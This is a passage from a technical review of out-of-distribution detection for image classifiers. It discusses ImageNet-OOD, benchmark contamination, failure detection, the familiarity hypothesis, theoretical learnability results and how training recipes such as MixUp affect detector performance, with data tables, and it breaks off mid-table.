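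Contamination adds to the gap between near-OOD and far-OOD scores. The formula gives an average ceiling of 90% for the two near-OOD sets, treating NINCO as perfectly clean, and 94.5% for the three far-OOD sets. Part of the measured gap could therefore exist even if truly OOD pictures were equally easy to detect in both groups.

The CIFAR benchmarks avoid the circularity because they group pictures by content. However, softmax does better on the far-OOD pictures with CIFAR-10 but not with CIFAR-100. A fairer test on ImageNet needs OOD pictures chosen for their content, from a source that matches the training data in style.

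### A test set that looks like ImageNet

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, tried to build such a test. They wanted new classes with as little covariate shift as possible, so they took all the pictures from ImageNet-21K, whose makers collected them in the same way as those of ImageNet-1K. They then removed ambiguous classes in several steps:

1. They removed the ImageNet-1K classes and all their ancestors and descendants in WordNet. "Frozen dessert" went, for example, because it includes the training class ice cream.
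2. They removed every kind of organism, because WordNet's links between living things are unreliable. It doesn't list cattle under "herbivore", for instance.
3. They removed classes that a classifier might reasonably treat as part of a broader known category. A network trained only on dogs and vehicles may in effect have learned to tell animals from vehicles, and it is then unclear whether a cat is new.
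4. They compared the remaining classes with their closest ImageNet-1K relatives by eye, and dropped pairs that people can't reliably tell apart, such as violas and violins.

ImageNet-OOD has 31,807 pictures in 637 classes. Selecting the classes took 20 hours, and a final check for mislabelled pictures took six. If one person did that check, it allowed less than a second per picture, so some accidental contamination may remain. The second step also means that ImageNet-OOD can't test whether a detector flags a new species, which is what much of NINCO tests.

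The ImageNet-OOD experiments covered nine detectors and 13 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet-1K. The table gives AUROCs in %, averaged over the networks. Max-Cosine uses the angle between the features and the weights of the best-matching class.

| Detector | ImageNet against OpenImage-O | ImageNet against ImageNet-OOD | Renditions of known classes against ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
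| Maximum softmax | 84.6 | 79.8 | **48.0** |
| Maximum logit | 87.9 | 80.5 | 40.4 |
| Max-Cosine | 85.8 | **80.7** | 36.3 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 79.9 | 38.9 |
| ViM | 88.9 | 79.8 | 35.9 |
| ASH-B | **90.1** | 79.5 | 46.2 |
| ReAct | 82.7 | 63.4 | 35.0 |
| Mahalanobis | 76.0 | 64.8 | 37.8 |
| KNN | 76.0 | 59.3 | 36.9 |

On OpenImage-O, ASH-B beats softmax by 5.5 points and ViM beats it by 4.3. On ImageNet-OOD, no detector beats softmax by even one point. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to covariate shift in OpenImage-O. They found that, among the pictures on which the methods disagreed most, ViM tended to flag those that resembled textures and ASH-B those that resembled text. Both kinds were more common in OpenImage-O.

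These experiments included no transformers and left out GEN and the relative Mahalanobis score, the two detectors that beat softmax on all three networks in Shin and Kim's comparison. They also used the settings from each detector's original paper, which may have hurt methods such as ReAct on other networks.

*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) questions whether ImageNet-OOD is free of covariate shift, since its pictures did not come from the process that produced ImageNet-1K. The paper instead looks for OOD pictures in ImageNet-1K's own validation set, starting with images that an earlier relabelling project had assigned to none of the 1,000 classes. These pictures are also a source of contamination, because benchmarks treat the whole validation set as in-distribution and count an error when a detector correctly flags one as OOD.

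### New class or new look?

The last column of the table directly compares two kinds of change. The renditions come from ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, sculptures, toys and other depictions of 200 ImageNet-1K classes. A detector of new classes should score these renditions as more familiar than photographs from ImageNet-OOD. Every AUROC is below 50%, so all nine detectors tend to score the renditions as less familiar, though this tendency is weakest for softmax.

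The renditions might lie further from the training data. To check this, Yang and colleagues measured each picture's distance to the closest ImageNet-1K picture, using a separate network trained without labels. They divided each set into 100 groups by distance and fitted a line relating distance to AUROC. For energy, ViM and ReAct, the line for renditions had a significantly higher intercept, which suggests that these detectors respond more to a change of style than to a new class at the same distance. For softmax, the difference wasn't significant. The conclusion depends on whether that one network's distances measure the two kinds of change fairly.

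Another possible explanation is that the classifier mislabels many renditions, in which case a low score would be reasonable. Yang and colleagues therefore looked only at pictures that the classifier labelled correctly. They set each threshold to reject 75% of ImageNet-OOD and counted how many correctly labelled pictures it also rejected (in %):

| Detector | Ordinary ImageNet | Corrupted pictures | Renditions |
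|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 18.0 | **53.6** | **41.9** |
| Maximum logit | **17.8** | 65.6 | 58.7 |
| Energy | 19.3 | 67.4 | 61.2 |
| ViM | 22.2 | 85.3 | 68.8 |

The four detectors reject about the same share of the ordinary photographs that the classifier got right. On corrupted pictures, such as blurred or noisy ones, ViM rejects 85% of those the classifier got right, compared with 54% for softmax.

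Yang and colleagues also applied detectors to five ResNet-50s with random weights. They argued that AUROC should be about 50%, because an untrained network has learned no classes and so nothing is in-distribution for it. Instead, the detectors scored strongly blurred pictures as less familiar than ordinary ones, and noisy pictures and renditions as more familiar. AUROC on ImageNet-OOD stayed near 50%.

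Whether this counts as a failure of the detectors is debatable. Almost any function of the pixels, including a random network, will respond differently to blurred and sharp pictures. The experiment shows that a detector can separate such sets without any knowledge of classes, but it doesn't show how much of a trained network's score comes from such differences. It does support ImageNet-OOD as a test set, since the random networks barely separated its pictures from ImageNet's.

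OpenOOD's full-spectrum tests, which count altered pictures of known classes as in-distribution, support the same conclusion. On ImageNet-1K, most detectors' near-OOD AUROC drops by more than 10 points. This drop understates the problem, because the 45,000 ordinary test pictures still make up almost half of the in-distribution set. The rest are 10,000 corrupted pictures, 30,000 renditions and 10,000 newly collected photographs. AUROC over a mixture is the weighted average of the AUROCs for its parts, so softmax's fall from 76.0% to 60.8% implies an AUROC of about 47% on the added pictures alone. The same calculation gives about 53% for GradNorm, so both are close to the 50% expected from guessing.

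Training on varied pictures helps somewhat. Zhang and colleagues measured a full-spectrum near-OOD AUROC of 63.1% for softmax and 67.1% for GradNorm on a network trained with AugMix, which mixes altered copies of each picture.

### Flagging the classifier's mistakes instead

By the same weighted average, the ResNet-50 labels only about 35% of the added pictures correctly. Some researchers aim to flag the other 65%. In this task, called failure detection, a detector should accept a picture if the classifier labels it correctly and flag it otherwise, whatever the cause of the error. Any label for a picture from a new class counts as an error, because none of the available labels is right.

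According to Yang and colleagues, *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection in Image Classification* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2023) argues that all methods meant to catch a classifier's failures should be tested on a common benchmark that also takes the classifier's accuracy into account. Several studies of failure detection found that no newer detector beats the maximum softmax probability.

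The ImageNet-OOD experiments agree. On ImageNet pictures mixed with ImageNet-OOD, softmax had a failure-detection AUROC of 86.9%, compared with 84.1% for the maximum logit and 83.1% for energy. Yet the maximum logit was slightly better than softmax at detecting new classes in the same pictures. Splitting the ImageNet pictures by whether the classifier labelled them correctly explains this (AUROC in %):

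| Groups compared | Softmax | Maximum logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly labelled and new-class pictures | **86.9** | 86.3 | 85.4 |
| Mislabelled and new-class pictures | 54.7 | 61.8 | **62.4** |
| Correctly labelled and mislabelled pictures | **86.4** | 77.7 | 76.2 |

The maximum logit does better only because it gives higher scores to mislabelled pictures of known classes. It is no better at separating new classes from correctly labelled pictures. For a classifier with 76% accuracy, the difference in the first row lowers the maximum logit's new-class AUROC by 0.5 points and the difference in the second row raises it by 1.7, a net gain of 1.2. Failure detection should flag those mislabelled pictures, so giving them higher scores is a disadvantage there.

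Softmax has the advantage here, as picture C from the earlier example shows. With logits (12, 12, 2), its top probability is only 50%, which is misleading for finding new classes but is a reasonable sign that the label may be wrong.

Whether a detector should flag misclassified known objects as well as new ones depends on how the flagged pictures will be used. Misclassified known objects matter as much as new ones if a person will check the labels, but they are unwanted if the purpose is to collect examples of new classes for later training. Failure detection, which flags both, also makes classifiers harder to compare, because each one makes different mistakes and so has a different set of pictures to flag.

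### A held-out class that was still in the training data

Near-OOD tests made by holding out a class can also go wrong. Balachandran found such a case in a collection of scanned documents, where a detector had an AUROC of 32.6%, far worse than guessing. Memos were supposed to be the OOD class, but the network had trained on them, and they were also among the documents that defined "familiar" for the detector. The detector therefore scored memos as familiar, which counted as errors in the test. After he removed the memos and retrained the network, AUROC rose to 91.1%.

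He turned the symptoms into a test for this kind of leak. A class that the network has learned is easy to separate with labels, but a detector fitted to data that include the class won't flag it as unusual. The test reports a leak if a linear classifier trained with OOD labels reaches an AUROC of at least 95% while the best detector without labels stays below 65%. On networks trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, it caught 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and raised one false alarm in 32 clean cases.

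Balachandran then applied the test to 24 standard pairs of a trained network and an OOD dataset, and found no leaks. The test raised one false alarm, for a CIFAR-100 network tested on CIFAR-10, which is a difficult pair even without a leak. The memo case was therefore a mistake in one test, and Constantinou and colleagues, whose attention-masking method he was examining, had held out their own OOD class correctly.

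His audit didn't cover ImageNet's near-OOD sets, and it can't detect the kind of contamination found in SSB-hard. For example, he checked STL-10, which shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10, so most of its images show classes that a CIFAR-10 network has learned. The audit didn't flag STL-10 because detectors without labels could separate it from CIFAR-10 with AUROCs of 77% and 80%, presumably by style.

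## Why are inputs close to the training distribution the hardest to detect?

Flaws in the test sets explain only part of the difficulty. ImageNet-OOD was designed to exclude both the training classes and changes of style, yet no detector averaged an AUROC above 81% on it. Researchers have looked for other causes in the features that training produces, in what the detectors measure, and in the limits of learning from in-distribution examples alone.

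### Features that training had no reason to learn

A classifier only needs to learn features that separate its own classes. Fur and legs are enough to tell cats from airplanes and trucks, but dogs have both too. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a ResNet-18 on the cat, airplane and truck classes of CIFAR-10. It labelled 95% of the test pictures correctly, but its features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats. The Mahalanobis score separated dogs from the training classes with an AUROC of only 53.7%.

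LeNet-5, a very small network trained to tell automobiles from trucks, labelled dogs as trucks almost as confidently as it labelled real trucks. A dog looks nothing like a truck to a person, so an input can be close to the training data in a network's features without being close in content.

These classifiers had only two or three classes, and a network with 1,000 classes has to learn many more features. To find out how well those features distinguish unfamiliar inputs, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the penultimate features of both ID and OOD pictures, then tested it on held-out pictures from the same datasets. They call this classifier an oracle because a real detector has no examples of the OOD data to train on. The features came from two ResNets and two vision transformers trained on ImageNet-1K, and the OOD sets were ImageNet-OOD, Textures and iNaturalist. On the harder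 sets, the oracle still confused some OOD pictures with ID ones. Li and colleagues call the gap between the oracle's AUROC and 100% an irreducible error, which no feature-based detector could remove.

A linear oracle can miss information that the penultimate features contain. If OOD features surrounded the ID features on all sides, a straight boundary would separate them badly, while distance from the centre would work. Earlier layers may also contain information that the penultimate features lack. But the oracle can exploit any difference in style between two datasets, so a high score doesn't prove that the features describe the new classes. Its score is best treated as a rough estimate of the available information.

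### Useful directions among many useless ones

Even when the features contain enough information to distinguish ID from OOD inputs, a detector may fail to use it. Li and colleagues pooled the ID and OOD features, found the directions in which the pooled features varied most, and computed the Mahalanobis score using only the top 32, 64, 128 or 256, whichever gave the highest AUROC. This raised the score's AUROC by more than 10 points on average. For the vision transformers, it closed nearly the whole gap to the oracle, so most of their avoidable error came from irrelevant directions.

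Some of this gain might have been possible without any OOD images. Ren and colleagues had already found that the highest-variance directions were the informative ones on a CIFAR-100 network, and an operator can identify those from the training data. But the best directions also depended on the OOD set. With a small vision transformer, the 32 directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD improved detection on that set but made it considerably worse on Textures and iNaturalist. A detector that must handle all three sets therefore can't simply keep the best directions for each.

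The relative Mahalanobis score and ViM are designed to reduce the influence of irrelevant directions using only ID data. On the vision transformers, they performed little or no better than the plain Mahalanobis score on ImageNet-OOD, and sometimes worse. The version that used OOD data outperformed both methods on every network.

The Mahalanobis score's weighting may add to the problem. The score divides deviations in each direction by the usual spread in that direction, so it shrinks the useful signal if unfamiliar pictures differ mainly in directions with a large spread. Li and colleagues gradually replaced the covariance matrix of a ResNet-50's features with the identity matrix, which weights all directions equally. As they did so, the model described the ID features less accurately but became steadily better at detecting ImageNet-OOD. Balachandran regards this as independent support for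 his account of why weighting by spread hurts detection. However, Kim and Yoon found equal weighting slightly worse once they had normalised the features.

Balachandran also found, outside photography, that detectors fail to use information that is available to them. He compared detectors that had no OOD labels with a linear classifier that did, in 19 settings across seven datasets. Both used networks' responses to having attention heads switched off. The labelled classifier reached AUROCs of 87% to 100%, and no detector without labels closed the gap. In one setting, he trained on other newsgroups and held out posts about Mac hardware. Every detector without labels scored between 51% and 60%, while the labelled classifier scored 88%. The detectors missed information that the labelled classifier could use, and even that classifier was far from perfect.

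### Doubt about the label

Another weakness of logit-based scores is that a classifier can be unsure of the label for a familiar picture. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find ImageNet pictures with several correct labels, for example because they show several objects. These pictures come from the same distribution as the training data, but their scores indicated much less certainty than those of other ImageNet pictures. For a range of logit scores, the AUROC for distinguishing them from ImageNet-OOD pictures was only about 60%.

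If both objects produce high logits, the maximum logit should in theory handle such pictures, because logits don't lower each other as probabilities do. But each object takes up less of the image when there are two, so a network that averages its features over the image may respond less strongly to either. This could explain why changing the formula helped so little, although the experiment didn't test it. The 60% also comes from a deliberately difficult subset, so it shows where the logit scores fail rather than how well they do overall.

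The opposite error, confidence about an unfamiliar input, also occurs in language. Li and colleagues tested a version of the language model BART trained on Multi-NLI, a dataset of sentence pairs where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. The model classified 96.3% of ID pairs correctly. At thresholds that accepted 95% of ID pairs, the logit scores also accepted 95% to 96% of pairs from SNLI, a dataset based on image captions, so they did no better than guessing. For QNLI, which pairs questions with sentences from Wikipedia, the paper's table gives 83% to 88%, but its text gives a figure above 92%.

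The SNLI result is weak evidence of failure. SNLI has a different kind of text from Multi-NLI but the same three labels, so a detector should accept it if OOD means semantic shift. QNLI is a better test because a question can't follow from a sentence or contradict it in the way a statement can.

### Detecting what is missing

Logit scores can detect new classes even though training never taught the network anything about them. In *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, Dietterich and Guyer (2022) propose that the maximum logit succeeds mainly by detecting the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones.

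Suppose the logit for "dog" gets 3 points from fur, 2 from four legs, 3 from a muzzle and 2 from floppy ears, so a typical dog scores 10. An airplane activates none of these features and scores 0. A cat activates the fur and leg features fully and the muzzle feature by half, so it scores 6.5. The cat's slit pupils don't affect the score because the network has no feature that responds to them. If the network had needed only fur to separate dogs from its other classes, the cat would have scored as highly as a dog.

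The hypothesis therefore predicts that unfamiliar pictures activate fewer features. Dietterich and Guyer trained a network on six of the CIFAR-10 classes and counted how many features had an activation of at least 1 for each picture. Pictures from the six known classes had about ten such features on average, and pictures from the other four had about six.

The researchers used PASCAL VOC, a set of photographs in which annotators have outlined the objects, to check that the missing activity concerned the object and not the background. They trained a network on eight classes and treated seven others as novel. They then blurred the object in each picture of a known class, left the background sharp, and recorded which features changed. A feature that weakened must have responded at least partly to the object.

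This let them break down the fall in the top logit for each novel picture. In the picture with the lowest maximum logit, features that normally respond to the object and support the class lowered the logit by 6.2. Features that the object normally suppresses, and that count against the class, lowered it by another 1.1. All other features that responded to blurring together lowered it by less than 0.2. If the network had responded to novelty itself, features that detect an object and count against the class should have become more active, but they lowered the logit by only 0.13.

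How weakly the 857 novel pictures activated familiar features accounted for nearly all the variation in their scores. The sign reversed for the pictures that the network represented as most familiar, because their novel objects activated the familiar features more strongly than an average known object did. Several novel classes had a close relative among the known ones, such as cats and dogs or motorbikes and bicycles, and the overall AUROC was only 67%.

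Dietterich and Guyer tested three further predictions:

- **Hidden objects should cause false alarms.** When they blurred the known objects and compared these pictures with ordinary novel ones, AUROC fell from 67% to 54%.
- **Learning more classes should help.** They trained one network on ten CIFAR-100 classes and another on the same ten plus 80 more, then used the remaining ten as novel classes. Both networks used only the logits of the ten known classes for detection. AUROC rose from 75.7% to 88.6%.
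- **The maximum logit should beat the Mahalanobis score,** which also counts features that are irrelevant to the class. It did so on all five of their tests, for example by 88% to 60% on CIFAR-10.

All five tests used convolutional networks, and the last prediction fails on other networks. On the vision transformer ViT-B/16, the Mahalanobis score does better in Shin and Kim's near-OOD results, by 79% to 68%. Unfamiliar pictures also don't always produce weaker features. Müller and Hein found that NINCO's photographs had longer feature vectors than ImageNet's in many networks. The evidence therefore supports the familiarity hypothesis well as an explanation of the maximum logit on networks like those tested, but not of every detector.

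A far-OOD picture lacks most of the features of any known class, while a near-OOD picture has many of them. Shin and Kim describe the same pattern on ImageNet, where far-OOD pictures activate few of the feature directions characteristic of their predicted class, but near-OOD pictures activate them much as in-distribution pictures do. They therefore designed their per-class signal, PLUS, to detect unusual combinations within those directions. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) uses the term "familiarity trap" for the resulting errors, in which a network mistakes a new category for a similar known one with high confidence.

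A familiar object can also hide a new one in the same picture, because the familiar object activates all the expected features. Under the usual definition, that picture isn't OOD, since it shows a training class, but an operator looking for new kinds of object would still miss one. Dietterich and Guyer suggest finding the objects first and scoring each separately.

### What can be learned from familiar examples

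Better features might remove these errors, unless in-distribution (ID) examples alone can't provide enough information for detection. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied this possibility mathematically in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*. They call OOD detection learnable if one algorithm, given only ID examples, gets arbitrarily close to the best available detector as the number of examples grows. The same guaranteed rate must hold for every pair of ID and OOD distributions under consideration.

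They prove that this is impossible in general if the two distributions can overlap, meaning that some inputs could come from either. The proof for a given set of distributions assumes that some available rule makes no errors on ID inputs, that another flags every OOD input, and that the share of OOD inputs is unknown. Let $R^{\text{in}}$ and $R^{\text{out}}$ be a rule's error rates on ID and OOD inputs, and $\alpha$ the share of inputs that are OOD. Learning requires that

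$$\inf_h \bigl[(1-\alpha)R^{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha R^{\text{out}}(h)\bigr] = (1-\alpha)\inf_h R^{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha \inf_h R^{\text{out}}(h)$$

for every $\alpha$ below 1, where $\inf_h$ means the lowest value that any available rule can approach. In words, one rule must do as well on both groups as separate rules could do on each. Under the assumptions, the right-hand side is zero. The left-hand side isn't, because any rule makes errors where the distributions overlap.

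Suppose in-distribution (ID) inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs between 0.5 and 1.5. A detector must either accept or flag inputs in the shared region from 0.5 to 1. If 10% of all inputs are OOD, accepting the region gives an error rate of 5% and flagging it gives 45%. If 90% are OOD, the two rates swap. ID examples don't show what fraction of inputs are OOD, so they don't show which choice gives fewer errors.

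AUROC doesn't depend on the share of OOD inputs, but *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar impossibility result for it. An example from Li and colleagues helps explain why. Familiar inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and unfamiliar inputs follow one with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Flagging inputs far from 0 on either side, where the density of familiar inputs is low, gives an AUROC of 86%. Flagging the largest values gives 92%. But if the unfamiliar inputs had a mean of −2 instead, the second rule would score 8%, while the first would still score 86%. The best ranking depends on where the unfamiliar inputs lie, and the familiar ones contain no information about that.

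In the same example, the two distributions overlap everywhere, but a detector that uses only the familiar one still ranks 86% of pairs correctly. Detection can therefore be better than guessing even when the problem is "not learnable", because the theorem only rules out a guarantee of reaching the best possible result.

Detection can be unlearnable even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap. For example, familiar inputs might fill the range from 0 to 1 except for one narrow hole that contains all the unfamiliar inputs. A thousand training examples leave gaps of about a thousandth everywhere, so a much narrower hole looks like any other gap. Fang and colleagues prove this kind of result for sets of rules with limited complexity, as measured by VC dimension, provided that each input has some rule that flags it and that the rules can accept arbitrarily many inputs. Garov and Chaudhuri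 (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, prove it without limiting the rules, even if the number of examples needed may differ between distributions. This disproves Fang and colleagues' conjecture that limited complexity is enough for learnability whenever a perfect rule exists.

Fang and colleagues show that when in-distribution and out-of-distribution data don't overlap, fully connected networks can learn detection only if the number of possible inputs is finite, and that a large enough network is then sufficient. Digital pictures technically meet this condition. But a CIFAR picture has 3,072 colour values with 256 levels each, which allows about $10^{7398}$ different pictures, so a guarantee that depends on seeing enough of them has no practical use.

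Stronger assumptions give more useful results. In the table, "a fixed number of examples" means a number that can be set in advance for all the distributions considered.

| What the learner may assume | Is detection learnable? | Does a fixed number of examples suffice? |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | No | No |
| A known minimum gap between ID and OOD inputs | Yes | Yes, if the ID region has a known maximum size |
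| No overlap, and a known limit on how sharply the ID or OOD density changes | Yes | Yes, if the ID region has a known maximum size |
| No overlap, and an ID region without holes or dents, with its probability spread smoothly | Yes | No |

Far-OOD detection corresponds to the case where no unfamiliar input lies within a known distance $\tau$ of a familiar one. A detector can then safely accept everything within $\tau$ of a training example, and the accepted region grows as examples accumulate. Fang and colleagues prove that a nearest-neighbour detector works in this case, provided that the inputs lie in a bounded, closed region and the known classes are learnable.

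Near-OOD inputs aren't guaranteed to be separated from ID inputs by a gap. Fang and colleagues concluded that some near-OOD tasks may be unlearnable and left the general theory open. Garov and Chaudhuri give a partial answer, shown in the third row of the table. If the OOD density can't change sharply, it can't concentrate much probability in a narrow hole in the ID region, so few OOD inputs lie very close to ID ones. If the ID density can't change sharply, it must be low near the region's boundary, so the detector can flag low-density areas while wrongly flagging few ID inputs.

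These guarantees may still require far too many examples. Covering a unit square with points a tenth of a unit apart takes about 100 points, but covering a ten-dimensional unit cube takes about 10 billion. Real pictures occupy only a small part of the space of possible pictures, which reduces the number needed, but nobody knows the gap or the smoothness limit for a dataset such as ImageNet.

Overlap between the pictures themselves may also be uncommon. People can tell a sharp photograph of a dog from one of a cat, and in the three-class network the overlap was in the features. For clear photographs, overlap therefore comes mostly from what the network learned, so the theory describes the consequences of poor features more than a separate cause. Small or blurred pictures are the exception, because they are ambiguous even to people.

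### Do the detectors answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues draw a much broader conclusion from their experiments, calling detection based on features or logits "fundamentally flawed" and arguing that no better score can repair it. Feature-based detectors measure how far an input's features are from those of the training data, and logit-based detectors measure how uncertain the label is. Neither measurement establishes whether the input comes from a different distribution.

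Bayes' rule gives the argument its strongest form. If $\pi$ is the share of inputs that are OOD, the odds that an input $x$ is OOD are

$$\frac{P(\text{OOD}\mid x)}{P(\text{ID}\mid x)} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{p(x\mid \text{OOD})}{p(x\mid \text{ID})} .$$

Training data provide information only about $p(x\mid \text{ID})$, so every detector must assume something about OOD inputs, explicitly or implicitly. More ID data can't correct a wrong assumption, and neither could a perfect model of the ID data, as the example with two normal distributions shows. Using a classifier's features adds another problem, because training may have discarded the information needed to distinguish OOD inputs from ID ones.

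The paper supports this by testing common remedies:

- **Combining features and logits.** Adding the Mahalanobis and softmax scores helped some networks on Textures but gave no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. When the features of ID and OOD pictures coincide, so do the logits computed from them.
- **An extra class for everything else.** A network learned to tell keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It then recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.
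- **Outlier exposure.** Training a CIFAR-10 classifier to be uncertain about other pictures improved detection on most sets with new classes, but not on handwritten digits. It also lowered accuracy by more than 10% on altered pictures of known classes.
- **Uncertainty about the network's weights.** Here the hope is that the many weight settings consistent with the training data will disagree on unfamiliar inputs. As the amount of ID data grew, the settings became more alike and detection got worse.

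The last result comes from a single linear layer, and a large dataset can determine such a layer's weights almost completely. The argument is less convincing for a full network, where different sets of weights can give the same outputs on every familiar input but different outputs elsewhere. The result for the extra class supports the paper more strongly. It is consistent with Lee and Kang's finding that detectors fitted to one OOD dataset often lose much of their advantage on others.

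Still, a score can be useful even if it measures something other than whether a picture is OOD. Unfamiliar pictures tend to have unusual features or uncertain labels, although many individual ones don't. Li and colleagues emphasise that the softmax score accepted well over half of OOD pictures (66.5% on average, over 14 networks and three OOD sets) at a threshold that accepted 95% of ID pictures. It therefore caught 33.5% of the OOD pictures, almost seven times the 5% that guessing would catch at the same ID acceptance rate. On the standard near-OOD sets, Shin and Kim's best results reach AUROCs of about 80%.

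Flaws in the test sets also exaggerate some of the failures. One of the paper's main examples is the "striped" class from Textures, on which all the logit scores did about as badly as guessing. Bitterwolf and colleagues had noted two years earlier that this class often shows zebras, which are an ImageNet-1K class, so high confidence is correct for those pictures. Zebras are probably not the whole explanation, though. If a detector caught every striped picture without a familiar object, its AUROC could fall to 50% only if at least half of the class contained familiar objects. If it scored the pictures with familiar objects like ordinary ImageNet ones, the whole class would have to contain them. Only about a quarter of Textures as a whole does, so the scores probably also missed many pictures of other striped things.

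Similar flaws could explain some of the oracle's errors. Even with the largest network in the comparison, a DINOv2 vision transformer pretrained on internet pictures, the oracle fell more than 5 points short of a perfect AUROC on ImageNet-OOD. If the oracle ranked correctly labelled pictures perfectly and scored mislabelled ones like others of their true kind, the shares of pictures wrongly labelled as ID or OOD in the two datasets would have to add up to about 10% to cause an error of that size. ImageNet-OOD was checked for mislabelled pictures, so wrong labels probably account for only part of the shortfall.

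The same comparison also shows how much broader training can help. These are the shares of ImageNet-OOD that two logit scores accepted (FPR95 in %):

| Network | Maximum softmax | Maximum logit |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83.2 | 84.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 77.4 | 80.4 |
| ConvNeXt V2-L | 69.6 | 71.0 |
| ViT-L/14, CLIP | 68.6 | 68.5 |
| ViT-G/14, DINOv2 | **56.2** | **44.8** |

Li and colleagues accept that pretraining on many classes is useful, but point out that a large gap remains between the best detector and the oracle at every size. Their argument is also mainly about classifiers trained only on the known classes, and a network pretrained on internet data is not one.

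Pretraining may help partly because the networks have already seen the supposedly unfamiliar classes. In a comparison of 54 networks, softmax's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was much higher for networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, although their accuracy on ImageNet-1K hardly differed from that of similar networks. ImageNet-OOD consists entirely of ImageNet-21K pictures, so those networks had trained on the test classes. Dietterich and Guyer's experiment with 80 additional classes avoids this problem because the ten novel classes were absent from training. Its gain of 13 points is the clearest evidence that learning to separate more classes produces features that also help detect classes the network has never seen.

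## Do better classifiers and class-specific features close the gap?

Detectors compute their scores from a classifier's features and logits, so training a better classifier might improve them all at once, and early results were encouraging. In *Open-Set Recognition: A Good Closed-Set Classifier Is All You Need?* (2022), Vaze, Han and colleagues found that networks with higher accuracy on the known classes were also better at recognising unknown ones. Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan reported in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) that large vision transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21K raised the AUROC for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, a difficult near-OOD pair, from about 85% to 96%.

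Such comparisons can't show that accuracy is responsible, because the better networks also differ in architecture, size or training data. Later results were less consistent. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) found that more accurate networks were better at OOD detection on small datasets but worse on large ones. Each trend is based on only four training methods, two of which are versions of outlier exposure.

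### Fifty-six versions of one network

Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) varied only the training in *One Model, Many Behaviors*. They tested 21 post-hoc detectors on each of 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet-1K, retuning any detector settings for each network. The eight test sets included OpenOOD's two near-OOD and three far-OOD sets, handwritten digits, small pictures of clothing, and NINCO's synthetic images.

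Average AUROC rose with accuracy up to the level of the ordinary ResNet-50, which labels 76.19% of pictures correctly, and then fell. The rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.38 up to that point and −0.08 beyond it. These coefficients understate the trend because they treat each combination of network, detector and type of test set as a separate point, so differences between detectors and test sets hide much of the effect of training. With one average per network, the rank correlation is about 0.76 up to the ordinary network and −0.58 from there on. The ten most accurate networks average an AUROC of 81.7%, compared with 89.1% for the ordinary one, and none of them is within two points of it.

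Accuracy itself probably causes neither trend. The rise comes mainly from adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to mislead it. As the permitted alterations grow, accuracy falls from 75.9% to 54.6% and AUROC from 88.9% to 70.6%. Within each of the other large families of training methods, the correlation was not significant. Two recipes from the timm software library, A1 and A1h, differ by only 0.01 points in accuracy but by 9 points in AUROC.

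### What MixUp does to features and logits

Several of the recipes that lower AUROC blend training pictures. MixUp overlays two pictures and blends their labels in the same proportion. If a blend is 70% dog and 30% truck, the ideal output gives the two classes those probabilities, which requires a gap of only $\log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85$ between their logits. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one picture into another and divides the label in a similar way. Both methods discourage large gaps between logits, as label smoothing does. TorchVision 2, a recipe from a widely used software library, combines MixUp, CutMix and label smoothing with stronger augmentation, and averages the network's weights during training.

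The supplement to *One Model, Many Behaviors* compares these recipes with ordinary training. The FPR95 columns are for iNaturalist, a far-OOD set of plant images, and the last column averages over all 21 detectors and eight test sets.

| Training | Accuracy (%) | Average feature length (ordinary = 100) | Maximum logit, FPR95 (%) | ReAct, FPR95 (%) | Average AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.2 | 100 | 30.6 | 16.8 | 89.1 |
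| MixUp | 77.6 | 76 | 57.7 | 40.5 | 84.1 |
| CutMix | 78.6 | 48 | 70.9 | 58.5 | 79.7 |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.9 | 34 | 77.5 | 88.6 | 74.3 |

With TorchVision 2, the features are about a third as long as with ordinary training and have a quarter of the variance. Activations close to zero are roughly a hundred times as common. The participation ratio, which measures how many directions share the variance, falls with MixUp but doubles with TorchVision 2, so the features don't simply collapse into fewer directions.

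The damage arises because the gap between familiar and unfamiliar pictures shrank more than the spread within each group, so their maximum logits overlap more. Shorter features alone can't explain it. If every feature vector shrank by the same factor, the logits would shrink with it (apart from the last layer's offsets) and the ranking of pictures would hardly change. ReAct also loses the contrast in average activations it relies on.

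MixUp may do much less harm to near-OOD detection. Wang, Vaze and Han trained ResNet-18s with and without it, and its effect depended on the source of the unfamiliar pictures (average AUROC in %):

| Score | Other datasets, ordinary | Other datasets, MixUp | Held-out classes, ordinary | Held-out classes, MixUp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 93.4 | 87.8 | 88.9 | 89.1 |
| Maximum logit | 94.4 | 86.6 | 90.3 | 90.7 |
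| Energy | 94.5 | 83.5 | 90.3 | 90.6 |

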